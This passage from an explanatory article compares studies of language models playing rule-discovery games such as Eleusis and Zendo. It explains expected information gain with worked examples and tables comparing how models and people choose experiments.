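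All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, it was often correct only about 20% of the time. An 80% chance of being right would justify announcing the rule, but at 20%, announcing it immediately loses 1.4 points on average compared with waiting a turn.

The way a round ends probably exaggerates this gap, because a correct rule soon ends the round, while a wrong one can last for many turns and be counted on each one. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated, which makes its long delays more surprising.

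Louapre didn't test people, but his way of checking whether two rules are equivalent is worth copying. If the hidden rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can follow, and no further play can distinguish this rule from "only red cards". He therefore turned each rule into a program, simulated 100 continuations of the game and accepted any rule that gave the same answers as the hidden one.

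### Choosing experiments by calculation

In FalsifyBench and Eleusis, the language model chooses its own tests. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) instead used a calculation to choose them. Its task comes from the board game Zendo, in which players build small scenes out of blocks to discover a hidden rule about the scenes.

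The player sees one scene that follows the rule, tests seven scenes of its own and then classifies eight new ones, half of which follow the rule. The ten rules include "there's a red" and "a red is bigger than all non-reds". People built the scenes on a screen, while the system received descriptions of each block's colour, size and position. The method works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes short rules, and GPT-3.5 translates each one into a program.
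2. The system weighs the rules by how short they are and how well they explain the results so far.
3. GPT-4 Turbo suggests scenes that would support or contradict each rule. The system tests the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 Turbo revises the rules that explain the results worst, and the loop returns to step 2.

The weighing and revising form a particle filter, in which each candidate rule is a particle. Piriyakulkij and Ellis later used a similar limited pool of rules to reproduce order effects in the number game.

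Expected information gain is the amount by which a test should reduce the player's uncertainty about the rule. If $H$ is the entropy of the rules' probabilities and $p$ is the chance that the test gets a "yes", then

$$\text{EIG} = H_{\text{now}} - \big[\,p\,H_{\text{after yes}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{after no}}\,\big]$$

Suppose the first scene has two small red blocks that touch and lie on their sides. Four rules fit it and seem equally likely: "there's a red", "all are the same size", "some touch" and "nothing is upright". The entropy over these rules is therefore 2 bits.

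| Scene to test | Rules that predict "yes" | Rules left after "yes" | Rules left after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small red blocks, touching, on their sides | All four | 4 | – | 0 bits |
| A small red and a large blue block, upright and apart | "There's a red" | 1 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| A small red and a small blue block, upright and apart | "There's a red", "all are the same size" | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |

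In the second row, a "yes" leaves no uncertainty and a "no" leaves three rules, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. A "no" has a probability of 3/4, so the expected gain is $2 - 0.75 \times 1.58$, or 0.81 bits. The scene in the third row is the best test because either answer eliminates half the rules.

If the player's favourite rule is "there's a red", all three scenes are positive tests, but one gives no information and another is as informative as a yes/no question can be. Counting positive tests would not show this difference.

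Choosing tests this way, like weighing rules, can't find the true rule if it isn't on the list. Suppose the true rule is "there's a small block". The scene in the third row gets a "yes", leaving "there's a red" and "all are the same size". Two large blue blocks then get a "no", which leaves only "there's a red", so the player is certain of a wrong rule despite choosing the best test both times.

### Strict rules and rules with exceptions

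Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran their method in two versions. One treats rules as strict, so a single contradictory result eliminates a rule. The other allows exceptions. On average, it assigns a "yes" a probability of about 70% when a scene fits the rule and about 10% when it doesn't. This makes each test less informative. At these rates, the expected gain of the scene in the third row falls from 1 bit to 0.30.

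The comparison with people uses data from 30 participants whom Bramley and colleagues tested in 2018. Random answers would score 4 out of 8.

| | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 |
| People | 5.26 |
| Method with exceptions | 5.35 |
| Method with strict rules | 6.55 |

The strict version was the most accurate, but the version with exceptions behaved more like people. It explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy across rules and types of scene, against 10% for the strict version and 25% for the model playing directly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that people consider rules with exceptions even in a game where the rules are strict. But people may also forget or misread earlier scenes, and a model that treats the results as less than fully reliable would reproduce the effects of those mistakes too.

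The study also compared ways of choosing the experiments.

| How the system chose its experiments | Score with strict rules | Score with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model picks | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Random scenes | 5.84 | 5.03 |
| Highest expected information gain | 6.55 | 5.35 |

The language model's own choices were worse than random ones. Its suggestions also did not improve the choices the system calculated. The system scored 6.55 whether it chose from ten scenes the model had suggested or from ten random ones.

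The wording of the request seems to have mattered, though. For the first row, Piriyakulkij and colleagues asked the model for a good experiment. When they instead asked for scenes that would support or contradict the candidate rules, and used a single suggestion without selection, the strict version scored 5.73, about the same as with random scenes.

### Zendo with images

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), by researchers at TU Darmstadt and elsewhere, presents the scenes as images and requires the player to state the rule. The player starts with one scene that follows the rule and one that doesn't. It then describes a new scene, which a program draws, and predicts whether the scene follows the rule. It may announce a rule only after a correct prediction. If the rule is wrong, it sees a scene that shows why. The game ends when the player finds the rule or has seen about 30 labelled scenes.

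The Darmstadt team tested models on 22 rules, and 19 people from the team's institution each played games with up to six of those rules. On these six, people won 73.3% of their games and GPT-5-mini (2025) won 40%. The table also includes GPT-5-mini's results when it received exact descriptions of the scenes instead of images.

| Hidden rule | People | GPT-5-mini, images | GPT-5-mini, text |
|---|---|---|---|
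| At least three yellow blocks | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| All three shapes | 9 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| A yellow piece on top of a wedge in one particular position | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| As many blue pieces as red | 7 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| At least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| An odd number of flat wedges | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

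When GPT-5-mini received the scenes as text instead of images, it won 10 of 18 games (56%), so trouble seeing the scenes may account for about half of the gap between its performance and people's. Over all 22 rules, text raised its success rate from 44.5% to 57.6%. The samples are small, and people also had to work from images.

Two stronger models from 2026 didn't clearly do better with images. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 45.5% of the 22 games and Claude Opus 4.8 won 18.2%. Claude won twice as many (36.4%) when it only had to describe the images and suggest experiments while a search program looked for the rule.

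Claude could announce a rule only on turns when it predicted the answer correctly, which may have limited its performance. It predicted only 29% of the answers correctly. Random guessing would have been right half the time, and the paper doesn't explain why Claude did worse than that.

This requirement also penalises good experiments. A scene that splits the plausible rules evenly has the highest information gain, but its answer is as unpredictable as a coin flip. People predicted 54% of the answers correctly. The team's version of the method from the 2024 Zendo study, using GPT-5-mini, predicted 75% but found the rule in only 13.6% of games. High accuracy may just mean that the player chose scenes that were too easy to predict.

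Several differences may explain why the 2024 method did poorly here after beating people at classifying new scenes. It now had to state harder rules exactly and work from images, although even with text it won only 24.2%. The Darmstadt team also used the version that allows exceptions, which was the less accurate of the two in the earlier study.

### Experiments that teach almost nothing

To measure how informative the experiments in the text version were, the Darmstadt team had a program search for the 20 most probable rules that fitted all the scenes so far. They calculated how evenly each new scene divided those rules. After about ten scenes, the expected information gain was close to zero for both GPT-5-mini on its own and the version of the 2024 method. Both kept proposing scenes much like those they had already seen.

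Random scenes still provided information, so the rules weren't yet settled at that point. They had the second-highest gain overall, behind only a program that looks for scenes on which two candidate rules disagree. *Playing ZendoWorld* gives no success rate for random experiments, but the 2024 study found that they raised accuracy too. A model that builds its tests around a wrong guess can end up testing differences that don't matter, while a random scene changes many features at once.

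Random tests work in Zendo because many scenes follow the rules and many don't, but they would be nearly useless in FalsifyBench. If one word in ten names an animal, three random words will all be animals only once in a thousand tests, so nearly every answer will be an uninformative "no".

In ZendoWorld, the rules announced by both people and models also became less similar to the hidden rules, on average, late in the games. For example, when the hidden rule was "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid", one person and GPT-5-mini each had an almost correct rule by their seventh announcement. After seeing a scene that contradicted it, both changed their rules too much and moved further from the right answer.

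### What the four games have in common

The games measure different abilities, so their scores can't be compared directly.

| | FalsifyBench | Eleusis | Zendo (2024) | ZendoWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the player tests | Three words | A card from its hand | A scene | A scene |
| What counts as success | Stating the rule | Stating it early, with few wrong attempts | Classifying eight new scenes | Stating the rule |
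| Cost of a wrong rule | One turn | Two points | None | One of about 30 scenes |
| People tested | None | None | 30 | 19 |

The two Zendo studies have the most similar results. Both found that language models choose worse experiments than a random generator does, although the studies tested models from different years and used different measures. The FalsifyBench results are partly similar, because the models without reasoning training mostly made tests that couldn't refute their guesses. But its best reasoning models made mostly negative tests, so not all language models test poorly. Eleusis didn't measure how informative the cards were.

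FalsifyBench and ZendoWorld also each describe a player that was close to the answer but, after a refutation, abandoned the useful part of its rule along with the faulty part. GPT-5.2-Chat, for example, went from "tangible physical objects" to counting syllables, when it only needed to add that the objects were man-made. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the player already had the evidence it needed.

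None of the four studies tested the later 2026 models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, where players also have to gather their own evidence. Those models may choose better tests, but ARC-AGI-3 scores don't separate choosing a test from drawing the right conclusion. Expected information gain measures only the choice of test, and it could be calculated for the moves in any game whose possible rules a program can list.
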